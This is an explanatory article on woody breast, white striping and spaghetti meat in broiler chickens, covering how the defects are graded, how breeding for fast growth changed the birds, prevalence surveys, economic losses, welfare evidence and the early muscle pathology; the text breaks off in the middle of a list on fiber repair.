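# Woody breast and white striping in modern broiler chickens

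## What are woody breast and white striping, and which chickens get them?

Woody breast and white striping are defects in the breast muscle of broilers, which are chickens raised for meat and usually slaughtered at five to nine weeks of age. In woody breast, also called wooden breast, the muscle becomes hard and pale and often bulges. In white striping, white lines of fat and connective tissue run along the muscle. Both are myopathies (diseases or structural defects of muscle) and occur in the pectoralis major, the large outer muscle sold as breast fillet. They became widespread in the 2010s, after breeding companies had spent decades selecting chickens for fast growth and large breasts.

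Meat with these defects is not a health hazard. According to the *Broiler Myopathies Handbook* from Aviagen, one of the main breeding companies, authorities in the United States and Britain treat the defects as a quality issue, though inspectors may reject some of the meat in severe cases. The defects lower the value of the fillet, the cut for which the industry bred the bird.

### How an inspector recognizes the defects

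Inspectors find woody breast mainly by touch. A normal raw fillet is soft and bends easily across its middle. An affected one has a firm patch, usually in the thick part toward the front of the bird, and in bad cases the whole fillet is stiff. The surface may be paler than normal, with small hemorrhages and a film of sticky yellowish fluid. Inside, fat and scar-like tissue have replaced some of the muscle. A trained person can also feel the hardness in a living bird, according to *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* (2023), by Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues at Aviagen. Affected chickens show no clinical signs, according to the Merck Veterinary Manual, so farmers have little reason to check for it.

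White striping is visible only after slaughter. The stripes run parallel to the muscle fibers, consist mainly of fat, and range from thin lines to bands 3 or 4 millimeters wide. Like the hardness of woody breast, they are most prominent in the front and middle of the muscle, but a striped fillet can still feel soft.

Both defects come in every degree, and researchers divide that range into grades. Aviagen's score card has four:

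| Score | Woody breast | White striping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hard area anywhere | No stripes |
| 1 | One hard area, at the top, middle or bottom, over no more than about 30% of the breast | Noticeable stripes over about 30% of the surface |
| 2 | Hard areas in two neighboring parts, or over about 50–60% of the breast, or a breast that is hard all over but still bends across the middle | Thin stripes (under 2 mm) over the whole surface, or some thicker ones (3–4 mm) over about 40% |
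| 3 | Hard all over and no longer flexible across the middle, sometimes with yellow fluid or hemorrhages on the surface | Extensive cover of thick and thin stripes together |

Aviagen intends the card for research, and processing plants sort their fillets by other criteria. Scales also vary between studies, even within one company. A score of 2 meant severe in one Aviagen feeding trial and moderate in another. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if the scales match. Hoque, Owens and colleagues (2026) report in *Changes in Muscle Fiber Growth and the Emergence of Muscle Myopathies* that hand scores nevertheless agree closely with the force a machine needs to compress a fillet. They caution that scoring by hand takes expertise and steady temperature and light.

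Spaghetti meat is a related defect of the same muscle, but the meat feels soft instead of hard. The bundles of fibers separate, so an inspector can pinch up loose strands or pull the meat apart by hand. Aviagen's staff have not been able to find it on the farm immediately after a bird dies. It develops over the following hours, and slow chilling and rough plucking make it worse.

One fillet often has more than one defect. Che and colleagues examined 9,200 fillets from Ontario flocks whose birds weighed 2.36 kg on average. According to Hoque and colleagues' review, about half of these fillets had both woody breast and white striping, and 32.8 percent had all three defects. These must be separate groups, because Che's team found moderate or severe woody breast in about 82 percent of the fillets and some striping in 96 percent, which means at least 78 percent had both. Together, the two groups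 make up roughly five in six fillets. Nearly all of the striping was mild, though, and the overlap would be far smaller if mild cases were left out. Other work in the same review found only a moderate correlation between the two defects, so stripes are a poor guide to whether a particular fillet is hard.

### The muscle in a healthy bird

The pectoralis major pulls the wing down. The smaller pectoralis minor, or inner fillet, lies beneath it and raises the wing. It can develop a different defect, deep pectoral myopathy. Chickens walk for much of the day but flap only in short bursts, and their muscle makeup fits that pattern.

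A muscle fiber is a single long cell, and fibers differ in how they obtain energy. Red fibers burn fat and sugar with oxygen. They have many capillaries around them and many mitochondria, the cell structures where this happens, and they can work for a long time. White fibers contract faster and rely mainly on glycogen, a store of sugar inside the fiber. They can break glycogen down without oxygen, which is useful in a sudden effort when blood cannot deliver oxygen fast enough. But lactic acid then builds up, and the fiber soon tires.

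The pectoralis major consists almost entirely of fast white fibers (type IIB). In the thigh, about 70 percent of the fibers burn oxygen, which is why leg meat is darker. White muscle has few capillaries, so even a healthy breast has a sparse blood supply for its size.

In the egg, a chicken's muscles grow by adding fibers, which form when precursor cells fuse. The number of fibers is largely fixed by the time the chick hatches and depends mostly on its genes. After that, muscle gains mass as each fiber becomes thicker and longer. Muscle stem cells called satellite cells help by fusing with the growing fibers and supplying extra nuclei. A chick that weighs 44 grams at hatching and 2.2 kg at slaughter has multiplied its weight by fifty in about five weeks, while the number of fibers in its breast has stayed roughly the same.

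Breasts therefore grow larger mainly because their fibers get thicker. Hoque and colleagues compiled measurements from separate studies, in which the average fiber diameter was 18 micrometers before 1980, 29 in the early 2000s and 46 in recent birds. The comparison is rough because different laboratories measured different birds. If it is approximately right, the cross-sectional area of a fiber has grown about sixfold, since area increases with the square of the diameter.

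### How much the chicken has changed

The best record of how broiler growth has changed comes from old strains that researchers have kept alive without further selection. The University of Alberta has two, from 1957 and 1978. Its researchers raised 180 chicks of each alongside 180 of a 2005 commercial strain, Aviagen's Ross 308, all on the same modern feed. At 56 days, the birds weighed an average of 905 grams (1957), 1,808 grams (1978) and 4,202 grams (2005). Later reviews, among them *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, cite this experiment for an increase in growth of more than 400 percent. The increase in 56-day weight was slightly smaller, at about 360 percent, which made the 2005 birds 4.6 times as heavy as the 1957 birds.

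Feed has improved as well as chickens, and Havenstein and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two. In *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003), they took a 1957 strain and the Ross 308 of 2001 and fed each of them both a typical diet of 1957 and a typical diet of 2001. These were the average weights at 42 days:

| | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
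| 1957 strain | 539 g | 578 g |
| Ross 308 of 2001 | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

The Ross 308 on modern feed weighed 2,133 grams more than the 1957 chicken on old feed. Changing only the bird added 1,587 grams on the old feed and 2,094 grams on the modern feed. The average of those two figures is 86 percent of the total gain, which fits the researchers' estimate of at least 85 percent, as reported in Canadian Poultry Magazine. Modern feed added 39 grams to the 1957 chicken and 546 grams to the Ross 308, so much of the progress in nutrition helped only chickens with the genes to use it.

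Slaughter ages fell accordingly. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and six to seven weeks by the 1990s, and they now take five to six, according to the 2026 review *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. Tallentire and colleagues wrote in *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018) that a fast-growing broiler reaches 2.2 kg at 34 or 35 days. They calculated that a bird growing at the apparent biological limit would reach that weight only 1.2 days sooner. Producers who want heavier birds keep them longer. A current Ross 308 weighs about 4.3 kg at 56 days, according to the breeder's figures.

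Breeding has enlarged the breast more than the rest of the body. At five weeks of age, the pectoralis major makes up about 9 percent of body mass in a strain that breeders have not selected since the 1950s, and nearly 18 percent in a modern Ross 708. In the Alberta experiment, the muscle's share at 42 days rose by 79 percent in males and 85 percent in females between the 1957 and 2005 strains. The 2005 bird is nearly five times as heavy and has nearly twice the share of breast, so it carries eight or nine times as much of this muscle at the same age. Between 22 and 56 days of age, the 1957 strain ate 28 grams of feed to grow each gram of breast meat, and the 2005 strain ate 9.

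### Which chickens are affected

The Merck manual describes woody breast and white striping as a worldwide problem in fast-growing commercial broilers with a high breast yield, meaning a large share of breast meat in the body or carcass. Aviagen's handbook, however, reports myopathies (muscle disorders) in all modern types of broiler, including slow-growing crosses, with a higher risk in birds raised to more than 3 kg. The first signs can appear as early as 14 days of age.

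Slow-growing crosses can also develop the defects, but this is compatible with growth rate playing a large role, because these birds are slow-growing only relative to conventional broilers. The welfare schemes that call for them set growth limits of roughly 45 to 58 grams a day. A conventional broiler that reaches 2.2 kg in five weeks gains a little over 60 grams a day, and the 1957 strain in Alberta gained about 16. A slow-growing cross at 50 grams a day thus grows three times as fast as the 1957 strain. Aviagen, which sells fast-growing birds, has an interest in treating the defects in slow-growing crosses as evidence that fast growth is not to blame. Their presence in these crosses also doesn't show how often they occur.

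### The breeding pyramid

Farmers do not breed their own broilers. They buy chicks from the bottom of what the industry calls a breeding pyramid. At the top are the pedigree lines, purebred populations in which a company measures every bird and picks the parents of the next generation. Genetic improvement takes place only in these lines, and the tiers below multiply the birds and pass the improvement on. Pedigree birds produce great-grandparents, which produce grandparents. The company starts to cross its lines at the grandparent level, so the parent birds are already crosses, and their chicks, the broilers, usually combine three or four pure lines. Neeteson and colleagues put the time from selection in a pedigree line to the chick on a farm at around four years.

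Chickens suit this system because they have so many young. A hen has about 120 offspring a year and a cock close to 1,000, according to the University of Alberta, while a cow may have one calf. If half of a hen's 120 chicks are daughters and every tier breeds from all of them, one pedigree hen has 60 daughters among the great-grandparents, 3,600 descendants among the grandparent hens, 216,000 among the parent hens, and some 26 million among the broilers. Real numbers are lower, since birds die and companies do not use every daughter. Still, selection among a small population of pedigree birds determines the genes of an enormous number of broilers, and a flaw that spreads in a pedigree line reaches a similarly large number.

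Few companies make that choice. Neeteson and colleagues describe an earlier market of 10 to 20 breeders, most of which sold a single cross and depended on its success. From the 1980s on, the cost of research pushed them to merge, and a handful of large firms now offer many lines each. Most studies of woody breast use Ross birds from Aviagen or Cobb birds from its main rival, Cobb-Vantress.

A breeding company chooses which pedigree birds become parents according to a breeding goal, a weighted list of traits it wants to improve. For each trait, geneticists calculate every candidate's estimated breeding value, a prediction of how the bird's genes will affect that trait in its offspring. The calculation combines the bird's own measurements with those of its relatives. Relatives' measurements matter most for traits that nobody can measure on the candidate itself, such as white striping, which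 shows only on a carcass, when it is too late to breed from the bird.

In its simplest form the ranking is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of trait 1 × breeding value for trait 1) + (weight of trait 2 × breeding value for trait 2) + …

In an invented example, a breeding company gives breast yield a weight of 3 and sound legs a weight of 2. A cock with a breeding value of +2 for breast yield and −1 for legs scores 6 − 2 = 4. A cock with +1 for each scores 3 + 2 = 5 and ranks higher, although his offspring will have less breast meat. A trait the company leaves out has a weight of zero and cannot change the ranking. Real breeding goals contain dozens of traits, and companies also exclude some birds outright. Aviagen, for example, does not breed from any bird with a leg defect.

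Two quantities determine what such a ranking achieves. The first is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is due to additive genetic differences, which parents pass on predictably. In a country where all children eat well, most of the difference in adult height comes from genes, so heritability is high. If half the children went hungry, food would account for more of the difference and heritability would fall, even though nobody's genes had changed. The higher the heritability, the more reliably a bird's own measurement predicts its offspring's, and the faster selection works. Heritability does not explain why two populations differ. The broilers of 1957 and 2001 differ in weight mainly because of their genes, and would even if heritability within each strain were low.

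Genetic correlation measures how much the same genetic differences affect two traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. When two traits are correlated, selecting chickens for one can also change the other, even if nobody records it. Among Aviagen's pedigree broilers, the genetic correlation between live weight and leg defects is 0.24, so selecting for weight alone would worsen leg defects over time. Because the correlation is weak, many birds still have better than average breeding values for both traits, and a company that records both can breed from those birds.

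## When did the defects appear, how common are they and what do they cost?

### The first reports

Researchers described white striping before woody breast. Kuttappan and colleagues in the United States had published counts of striped fillets by 2012, and in 2013 they described the damage under the microscope. Bilgili of Auburn University in Alabama reported woody breast in 2013, and Sihvo and colleagues in Finland published a study of the diseased tissue in 2014, according to *Characterization of a novel chicken muscle disorder through differential gene expression* (Mutryn, Brannick and colleagues, 2015). The industry's first complaints are harder to date. *Spaghetti Meat Abnormality in Broilers*, a review from 2021, says the industry became alarmed about white striping, woody breast and spaghetti meat about ten years earlier. By December 2014, market reports of striped fillets were increasing,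 according to The Poultry Site's *New Investigations into Poultry Meat Quality Issue* (2014).

Aviagen has suggested that the defects may have existed before 2010 without anyone recognizing them. For white striping, this is very likely correct. In WATTAgNet's *White striping in broiler breast meat*, a trade article from about 2013, researchers recalled that about five years earlier, more than half of the fillets from 60-day-old, high-yielding broilers already had moderate or severe stripes. Since striping was already that common around 2008, it probably first appeared earlier.

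People could have missed white striping because the stripes are hard to see until someone removes the skin. The large birds that processors debone were also a recent development. Broilers over 2.7 kg made up 23 percent of the American market in 2000 and more than half in 2013. A veterinarian who did notice stripes could have attributed them to a lack of vitamin E and selenium, which also causes white streaks in muscle.

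Aviagen's suggestion is less convincing for woody breast, because workers who handle fillets all day would notice a stiff one. Van Niekerk's 2021 review for the Dutch food safety authority, *Welzijnsimplicaties van wooden breast syndroom bij vleeskuikens*, cites an experiment in which Barnes and colleagues found less woody breast in an unselected breed, comparable to the broilers of 1950, than in modern broilers. Mild cases may well have escaped attention in 2000, but severe ones probably became common only around 2010. Nobody seems to have graded fillets from the 1990s, so the starting date of either defect remains a guess.

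### How common is white striping?

Three Italian surveys published between 2013 and 2015 found white striping in 12, 43 and 78 percent of fillets. For the first, Petracci and colleagues at the University of Bologna graded 28,000 fillets, according to The Poultry Site's *Occurrence of White Striping under Commercial Conditions* (2013). The same group, with Lorenzi as first author, carried out the second. For the third, *Evaluation of White Striping prevalence and predisposing factors in broilers at slaughter*, Russo, Drigo and colleagues graded 400 breasts from each of 57 flocks at three slaughterhouses in September 2013. In order of publication, the figures look like a sixfold increase in two years.

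Heavier birds have more striping, which explains some of the difference. In Lorenzi's survey, 56 percent of fillets from heavy flocks had stripes, compared with 29 percent from medium ones. But weight cannot explain the gap between Petracci's survey and Russo's. Petracci's birds averaged 2.75 kg and 12 percent had stripes, while 70 percent of Russo's lighter group had them at 2.59 kg.

Different grading is the more likely reason. Some researchers count even the thinnest stripes and others do not, according to *Strisce bianche, petto legnoso, carne a spaghetti nei turbopolli*, an article in the Italian food magazine Il Fatto Alimentare. Russo's team graded stripes under 1 mm as moderate and wider ones as severe, with no lower limit, so any visible hairline counted. The severe share also differed, at 3 percent in Petracci's survey and 13 percent in Russo's lighter birds. Either the two teams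 also graded severe cases differently, or Russo's flocks were worse.

The Ontario survey shows most clearly how much the reported prevalence of white striping depends on which cases are counted. In *Prevalence of breast muscle myopathies (spaghetti meat, woody breast, white striping)*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2022) graded 2.2 percent of 9,250 fillets as moderately striped and none as severe. Including mild cases raises the total to 96 percent. Counting microscopic damage could raise it to 100 percent, since Russo's team found at least slight muscle damage and some fat between the fibers in all 21 breasts they examined that had no visible stripes.

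Smaller studies have also found high rates. Marciano, Ibelli and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Expression of Myogenic and Calcium Signaling-Related Genes in Broilers*, found stripes in 87 percent of 168 male Cobb 500 broilers in Brazil. In *Monitoring of white striping and wooden breast cases*, only 4 of 183 male Ross 308 broilers were free of them.

| Study of white striping | Country and live weight | Fillets | Grades | Any degree | Severe |
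|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petracci, 2013 | Italy, 2.75 kg | 28,000 | Moderate, severe | 12% | 3.1% |
| Lorenzi, 2014 | Italy, medium and heavy flocks (heavy: 3.0–4.2 kg) | Not given | Moderate (thin stripes), severe (thick) | 43.0% | 6.2% |
| Russo and colleagues, 2015 | Italy, 2.59 kg | 7,600 | Moderate (under 1 mm), severe (over 1 mm) | 70.2% | 13.3% |
| Russo and colleagues, 2015 | Italy, 3.64 kg | 15,200 | Same | 82.5% | 25.7% |
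| WATTAgNet, about 2013 | United States, "big broilers" (typically 3.4 kg) | Not given | Moderate, severe | About 75% | 10–15% |
| Marciano and colleagues, 2021 | Brazil, about 2.9 kg | 168 | Moderate (under 1 mm), severe | 87% | Not given |
| Che and colleagues, 2022 | Canada, 2.36 kg | 9,250 | Mild, moderate, severe | 96.0% | 0% |

According to popular accounts, white striping rose from about 5 percent of chickens in 2012 to over 90 percent by 2018 or 2019, but the first figure probably counts only severe cases. Van Niekerk cites a 2016 review by Kuttappan and colleagues for an increase in the United States from 5 percent in 2012 to 29 percent in 2015. She applies these numbers to all white striping in one passage and only to the severe form in another. Only the second reading fits Kuttappan's surveys of 2012 and 2013, which found some striping in 52 to 76 percent of American fillets.

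Comparing severe cases with all cases could explain roughly 55 to 84 percent of the apparent rise from 5 to 90 percent. If 52 to 76 percent of fillets already had some striping in 2012, this mix-up accounts for 47 to 71 of the 85 percentage points. The true share may be lower, since some of the American studies used heavy, high-yielding birds and the average chicken in 2012 probably had fewer stripes.

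The rest may be a real increase. Severe striping rose about sixfold in three years if Van Niekerk's second reading is right, and researchers writing for WATTAgNet also had the impression that the problem was getting worse. But Che's team found no severe striping in birds weighing 2.36 kg in 2019 and 2020, so any increase in severe cases seems to have been mainly in heavier birds.

### How common is woody breast?

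Early estimates of woody breast came more from experience than from surveys. Mutryn and colleagues cite a 2014 report by Owens that severe cases could affect about 10 percent of a flock, and anecdotes that up to half of a flock had the condition to some degree. Most later counts of severe cases are close to 10 percent, but counts that include milder cases vary widely.

In the broadest recent survey, *Prevalence of breast myopathies in broilers according to farming practices* (2025), Bourin, Darrigade and colleagues graded 50 fillets from each of 90 farms in Belgium, France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland in 2022 and 2023. Among heavy Ross 308 broilers raised indoors, 44 percent of fillets had woody breast and 11.8 percent had a severe form. The figures that Il Fatto Alimentare reported to Italian readers come from this survey.

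| Study of woody breast | Country and birds | Fillets | What counted as severe | Any degree | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sihvo, 2014 | Finland, 3.6 kg | Not given | Top of two grades | 65% | 12% |
| Petracci, unpublished, 2017–18 | Italy | 16,000 | Top of two grades | 60% | 18% |
| Che and colleagues, 2022 | Canada, 2.36 kg | 9,250 | Very firm throughout | 82.4% | 11.8% |
| Bourin and colleagues, 2025 | Europe, heavy Ross 308 indoors | About 1,750 | Score 2 or 3 on a scale of 0 to 3 | 44% | 11.8% |

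The Canadian and European surveys found the same severe share, although their totals differed nearly twofold. The match is partly a coincidence, because Bourin's team used one more grade and counted the top two as severe. Lake and colleagues (2021) scored 79 percent of birds above zero but only 2.1 percent as severe.

A comparison between farming systems can reverse depending on whether it counts all cases of woody breast or only severe ones. Bourin's team found woody breast in 51 percent of fillets from an indoor group they describe as slower-growing, compared with 44 percent in heavy Ross 308, but only 3.8 percent of the slower group's fillets were severe. An outdoor group with medium growth had 34 percent in total and 0.2 percent severe. Heavy Ross 308 with outdoor access had 14 percent in total and 2.1 percent severe, but that result comes from five farms, and the birds also differed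 in diet and sex.

Reported rates vary almost as much between controlled trials. *Impact of sample size of birds processed per pen in research settings* compares nutrition trials, most of which graded only some of the birds in each pen. Among Ross 708 males, 57.5 percent had no woody breast at 56 days in one trial, but only about 4 percent were free of it at 60 days in another. Four extra days of growth can hardly explain that difference. Even among commercial flocks in a single region, Ontario, the rate of severe woody breast ranged from 2.4 to 32.8 percent.

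The lowest figure comes from commercial production, where *Relationship among Sex, Skin Color, and Production Parameters of Broiler* reports woody breast in an average of 0.69 percent of 2.72 kg birds (range 0 to 11.5 percent). These birds were heavier than those in Ontario, where the total was more than a hundred times as high. A gap that large makes sense only if the graders counted few fillets other than those a plant would reject.

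### What happens to the meat

Affected fillets contain more fat and less protein. Petracci's group measured 223 percent more fat and 9 percent less protein in severely striped fillets than in normal ones, and 87 percent more fat and 3 percent less protein in moderately striped fillets. A normal breast fillet has only about 1 percent fat, so even severely striped meat remains lean. The fat also differs in composition, with less of the omega-3 fatty acids EPA and DHA in severely striped fillets, according to Russo and colleagues.

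Water loss matters more to processors, who often soak or inject fillets with marinade and sell the product by weight. Severely striped meat takes up less marinade, loses more liquid during cooking and takes less force to cut, while woody breast makes meat harder and chewier. In *Monitoring of white striping and wooden breast cases*, fillets with both severe striping and woody breast had the highest cooking losses and were the hardest. Woody breast also made the raw meat drip more liquid.

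In the same study, however, mild to moderate striping made no measurable difference to meat quality in medium-sized birds at six weeks. Early work by the researchers who wrote for WATTAgNet likewise found little effect on color, cooking loss or the force needed to cut the meat, although severe fillets held marinade less well. Most of the striped fillets in a survey that reports 96 percent striping therefore cook and taste much like normal ones.

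Shoppers may still object to how the fillet looks. When the same researchers showed consumers raw fillets, acceptance fell as the striping became more severe, and people complained that the meat looked fatty or marbled.

### What the defects cost, and who pays

Processors downgrade far fewer fillets than researchers grade as defective. Petracci told Il Fatto Alimentare in 2026 that Italian plants usually downgrade no more than 2 to 5 percent of breasts for all defects combined, with peaks of 7 to 10 percent in birds over 3 kg. Workers sort the fillets by eye and generally remove only the worst from sale as whole or sliced breast. The rest go to supermarkets, including fillets with obvious stripes. Petracci's numbers are an expert's estimate, since Italy has no official statistics and the companies did not answer the magazine's questions.

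Estimates of the financial loss are much less well supported. Papers commonly put it at $200 million to more than $1 billion a year in the United States. Marciano and colleagues cite two earlier works for this range, and *Spatial transcriptomic differences in the breast muscle of grower broilers* also cites other work for it. Che and colleagues cite one work for a loss of over $1 billion across North America. Domer (2025), in *Evaluation of broiler chicken strain and diet on growth performance, carcass yield*, puts the American loss at $200 million and attributes it to woody breast alone.

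None of these papers shows how the figures were calculated. The range seems to combine separate estimates rather than give the margin of error of one, and the region and defects they cover vary from paper to paper. Neither end of the range deserves much confidence until someone publishes the assumptions.

Petracci's rates allow a rough check of the cost estimates. Americans ate about 45 kg of broiler meat each in 2022, or about 15 billion kg in total. If a quarter of that was breast fillet and processors downgraded 5 percent of the fillets, they downgraded about 190 million kg. A loss of $200 million would then be about $1 per downgraded kilogram, which is plausible for fillets that end up in sausage. A loss of $1 billion would be more than $5 per kilogram, or $2.70 if processors downgraded 10 percent. That is hard to believe for meat they still sell, unless the estimate includes other costs,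 such as lost water and extra labor for sorting. Neither figure shows whether the industry is worse off overall, because the same birds yield more breast meat.

The processor bears most of the direct loss. In Italy, plants grind downgraded breasts with trimmings and other meat to make sausages, burgers, meatballs and breaded products. Italy's large poultry groups control the farming and own both the slaughterhouse and the processing plant, so a downgraded fillet just moves to another department. No Italian commodity exchange quotes a price for second-grade breasts, and according to Il Fatto Alimentare the farmer feels no direct effect. Costs may be higher where inspectors are stricter. Dutch inspectors reject part or all of a bird with woody breast, according to Van Niekerk.

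Consumers also lose, though less visibly, because a moderately striped fillet sold at the normal price gives them more fat and slightly less protein for their money. The breeding company is affected least directly because it sells breeding stock, not fillets. The defects cost it money only if its customers demand compensation or switch to another breeder.

### Do the defects harm the bird?

Van Niekerk searched the literature and asked colleagues abroad, but found no study designed to measure how woody breast affects welfare. She did find several indications of harm, mostly from small studies.

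Gall and colleagues (2019) kept a flock of 4,000 broilers and, in the last two weeks, found birds lying on their backs, unable to get up. The birds had trouble breathing but recovered once someone set them upright. Of 22 birds that died on their backs, 21 had woody breast. It is plausible that a chicken with a stiff breast muscle cannot right itself, and that its weight then presses on its chest. Lake and colleagues later found no difference between the lungs of healthy and affected birds, which fits the idea that the position causes the breathing trouble.

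The strength of this evidence depends on how common woody breast was among the surviving birds. If half of them had it, the chance of finding it in at least 21 of 22 dead birds would be about 1 in 180,000. If 90 percent had it, the chance would be about 1 in 3, and the result would mean little. The surveys show that either rate is possible in heavy males, depending on the grading. Barnes and colleagues also linked severe woody breast to sudden death and to death on the way to slaughter, but had only 40 birds per group.

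Using flock records from Ontario, Che and colleagues found that the odds of woody breast were 1.79 times as high in flocks that lost 2 percent of birds or fewer on the farm as in flocks that lost more than 3 percent. Flocks that stay healthy probably grow faster, and fast growth raises the risk. However, flocks with more deaths during transport had slightly more woody breast. These comparisons are between whole flocks, so they cannot show whether affected birds die more often.

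Some evidence suggests that affected birds have restricted movement. Kawasaki and colleagues (2016) reported that these birds stood leaning forward and that an examiner could not bring their wings together. The wing test could identify a physical limitation in a living bird, but they examined very few chickens. Ross (2019) tracked 25 fast-growing broilers by computer and found no difference in activity between birds with more and less woody breast. With so few birds, all housed individually, she could easily have missed a moderate effect. She suggested that more detailed observation might find changes that a measure of overall activity does not.

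A link between woody breast and a poor gait would not prove that the defect impairs walking, because fast growth and a large breast can make a chicken walk badly even if its muscle is healthy. Riber and Wurtz (2024), in *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, cite a comparison of six-week-old birds in which 8.8 percent of Ross 308 broilers and 0.3 percent of a slower-growing cross had a gait poor enough to change their behavior. A fair test would compare birds of the same strain, weight and breast size that differ only in whether they have woody breast.

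The largest gap in the evidence is whether affected birds are in pain. Van Niekerk notes that some of the tissue changes resemble conditions that cause chronic pain in people. This resemblance is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the birds are in pain. Researchers could test this by giving affected birds a painkiller and seeing whether their behavior changes.

### What the industry and welfare groups claim

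A spokesman for the National Chicken Council, the trade association of American chicken companies, said in BuzzFeed's *Our Giant, Fast-Growing Chickens Make For Bad Meat, Activists Say* that white striping affects only a "small percentage of chicken meat", mainly from larger birds, and does not harm the chicken's welfare. "Small percentage" is reasonable for fillets that plants downgrade, but wrong for fillets with visible stripes. The welfare claim goes further than the evidence allows, because a lack of studies does not show that the birds are unharmed.

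Compassion in World Farming, an animal welfare group, blames the defects on breeding for fast growth and large breasts. The same article mentions an experiment in which about 96 percent of 285 birds had white striping and woody breast. Such figures usually include many mild cases, so they are as misleading about meat quality as the council's "small percentage" is about how common the defects are. The group's broader complaint is that fast growth makes chickens suffer. Riber and Wurtz's review supports this complaint with evidence on lameness, heart disease and mortality, so it doesn't depend on white striping being painful.

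Campaigners also use the stripes as a sign of poor welfare that shoppers can see. The Slovak group Humánny pokrok photographed 388 chicken breast products in shops in October 2025 and reported stripes on 97.94 percent of them, according to info.sk. Of the 59 products with a welfare label, 57 (96.61 percent) had stripes. The head of the Slovak poultry union replied that veterinarians inspect every bird and that only official inspectors can judge the quality of food, but his reply did not dispute that the stripes were there. If nearly every package has stripes, whatever its label, their presence cannot help shoppers choose between products.

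## What happens inside the muscle as the defects develop?

Woody breast starts weeks before slaughter. Scattered muscle fibers die while others regrow beside them, and over time fluid, fat and collagen (the tough protein in scars and tendons) take up more of the muscle. Researchers need a tissue sample to see these changes, and they usually kill the bird to get it. Most of what they know about the order of events therefore comes from comparing different birds of different ages. Only two of the research groups below examined the same birds more than once.

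In 2012, Sihvo and her colleagues at the University of Helsinki collected 12 fillets from five- to six-week-old broilers at two Finnish slaughterhouses. Ten of the fillets were hard throughout and two were normal. Their 2014 paper on these fillets was the first peer-reviewed publication on woody breast, according to *Pathology of Wooden Breast Myopathy in Broiler Chickens* (Sihvo, 2019). In the hard fillets, dying muscle fibers lay next to regenerating ones. Fluid and loose connective tissue or scar tissue had pushed the fibers apart, and lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, had gathered around small veins.

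The mixture of dying and regrowing fibers means that the damage continues or recurs, because a single injury would leave all the damaged fibers at about the same stage of repair. But two normal fillets are too few to show how unusual each change is, and old damage gives little evidence of how it began, so researchers studied younger birds.

### The first three weeks

Papah, Brannick and colleagues (2017) at the University of Delaware recorded the earliest known changes. Their paper, *Evidence and role of phlebitis and lipid infiltration*, traced the disease to fat and inflamed veins. The team raised 350 male broilers for seven weeks and killed some each week, according to its summary in Zootecnica International, *Wooden Breast Disease*. In the first week, fat had already collected around small veins, some vein walls were inflamed, and there were clusters of fat-filled macrophages (immune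 cells that clear away debris).

A later review, *Fibroadipogenic progenitors*, overstates the strength of this experiment. It says the team took needle biopsies from the first week on and traced the early changes in birds that later developed woody breast. According to the team's own summary, it took biopsies only in weeks 2 to 4, to measure gene activity, and the microscope samples came from the birds it killed. Nobody can know whether a chick killed at one week would have developed woody breast. The biopsies did let the team follow individual birds, and *Glucolipotoxicity* reports that genes for fat metabolism were more active at two and three weeks in birds that had woody breast at seven weeks. Some of those birds may already have had a hard patch when the team took the biopsies.

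The Helsinki group's next experiment gives reason to doubt that early fat is a sign of disease. In *Wooden breast myodegeneration of pectoralis major muscle over the growth period*, Sihvo, Lindén and colleagues raised 240 male broilers, killed the 226 survivors at six set ages and felt their breast muscles. All 111 of the muscles they examined under the microscope had some fat around the blood vessels. Among the 68 birds killed at 18 or 24 days, those with woody breast had no more of this fat than the others. A weak link appeared only when the researchers included older birds. Some fat around the veins may be normal in a modern broiler, although the team graded only the amount of fat and did not count fat-filled macrophages.

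Inflamed veins are more closely linked to woody breast. Under the microscope, 29 of the 50 affected muscles had dense crowds of lymphocytes around and inside the vein walls, while none of the 61 unaffected muscles did. However, 10 of the 23 affected birds aged 18 or 24 days had no lymphocytes around their veins, although their muscles were already firm. If inflamed veins always came first, these birds should have had them, but a small sample can miss an inflamed vein, so the order remains uncertain. Lymphocytes also gather around vessels in other kinds of severe muscle damage, so they could be a consequence of dying fibers as easily as a cause.

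Fibers begin to die at about two weeks of age. Sihvo and colleagues found regenerating fibers at 18 days, and since these take a day or two to appear after fibers die, some fibers must have died earlier. At first only single fibers are affected. Mutryn and colleagues point out that this distinguishes woody breast from deep pectoral myopathy, the older defect of the inner fillet, in which a whole region of muscle dies.

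Hardness follows within days. The Helsinki team found none at 10 days, but more than a quarter of the birds had it at 18 days:

| Age | Birds | With woody breast | Of these, markedly hard | Of these, hard throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 46 | 0 | – | – |
| 18 days | 47 | 13 (28%) | 3 | 1 |
| 24 days | 21 | 10 (48%) | 6 | 5 |
| 35 days | 44 | 32 (73%) | 24 | 20 |
| 38 days | 51 | 27 (53%) | 17 | 17 |
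| 42 days | 17 | 11 (65%) | 2 | 4 |

In a second Helsinki experiment, researchers felt the muscle of 17 birds after death, with the skin removed, and found a hard patch in 2 of them at 15 days. A Japanese experiment described below shows that a trained person can find severe cases in living birds at 19 days. A study from Ohio State University, *Onset of white striping and progression into wooden breast* (2017), reports the first detection in living birds at day 42. It does not make clear when the team started feeling for hardness, so the result does not show how early it can be detected.

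The table suggests that a small, mildly firm patch spreads until the whole muscle is hard. Most of the patches at 18 and 24 days were at the tail end of the muscle, while all 29 patches in older birds were at the head end. Patches at the tail end may spread fastest, so that by 35 days the whole muscle is hard. But each row describes different birds, so nobody observed a patch spreading.

For the same reason, the table does not rule out recovery. The share of affected birds was lower after day 35, and few muscles were markedly hard at day 42. Chance is the more likely explanation, since the last group had only 17 birds from four pens. In the second experiment, the share rose from 36 percent at 36 days to 54 percent at 43 days.

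### How muscle replaces a dead fiber

Healthy muscle can repair this kind of damage. Sihvo sets out the usual sequence:

1. The fiber's outer membrane tears or leaks, and calcium spreads through the cell. The calcium activates enzymes that break down the fiber's proteins. Because a fiber is so long, often only one stretch of it dies.
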